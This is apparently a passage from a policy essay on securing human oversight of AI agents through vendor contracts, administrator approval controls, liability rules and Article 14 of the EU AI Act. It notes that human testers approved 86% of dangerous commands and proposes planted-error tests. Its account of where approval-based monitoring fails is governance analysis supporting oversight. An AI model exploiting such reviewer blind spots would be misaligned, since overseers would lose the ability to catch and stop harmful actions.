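A contract for an agent billed by the token could make corrections free for the rest of a run. Some users would then present new tasks as corrections, as some Cursor users may have done, so the vendor would need to limit the free corrections.

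Large customers have a good opportunity to ask for such terms. Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to move enterprise customers to multi-year contracts that offer cheaper tokens but require minimum spending and give no right to cancel. A customer that signs can't leave after an incident. In return, it could ask for regular detection tests, a higher limit on the vendor's liability, or the right to cancel if the catch rate falls.

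Administrator controls let the employer, who usually has more to lose than the individual developer, decide without negotiation which actions require approval. With auto mode, an organization can add actions that the automated reviewer must never allow, even if an employee requests them. This works well for a known danger, such as sending customer records outside the company, but it can't make a developer read the remaining approval requests.

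### Legal duties

Catalini and colleagues favor liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare, severe failures. In the numerical example, such a rule would be enough to make the firm pay for the check. The firm could still choose the cheapest effective method, whether a person, a test environment or a second model. But a small firm can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and insurers may refuse to cover the largest risks. For those cases, the law may need to require precautions.

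Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit scoring. An agent that ranks job applicants would fall under Article 14, while one that repairs a payment page or books a table generally would not.

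Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Under the new timetable, the duty begins on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Much will depend on what regulators accept as effective oversight. The testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands would have satisfied a rule that required only human approval. Article 14 requires more than approval but sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Regulators could ask providers to test their systems with planted errors and report how many the reviewers caught.
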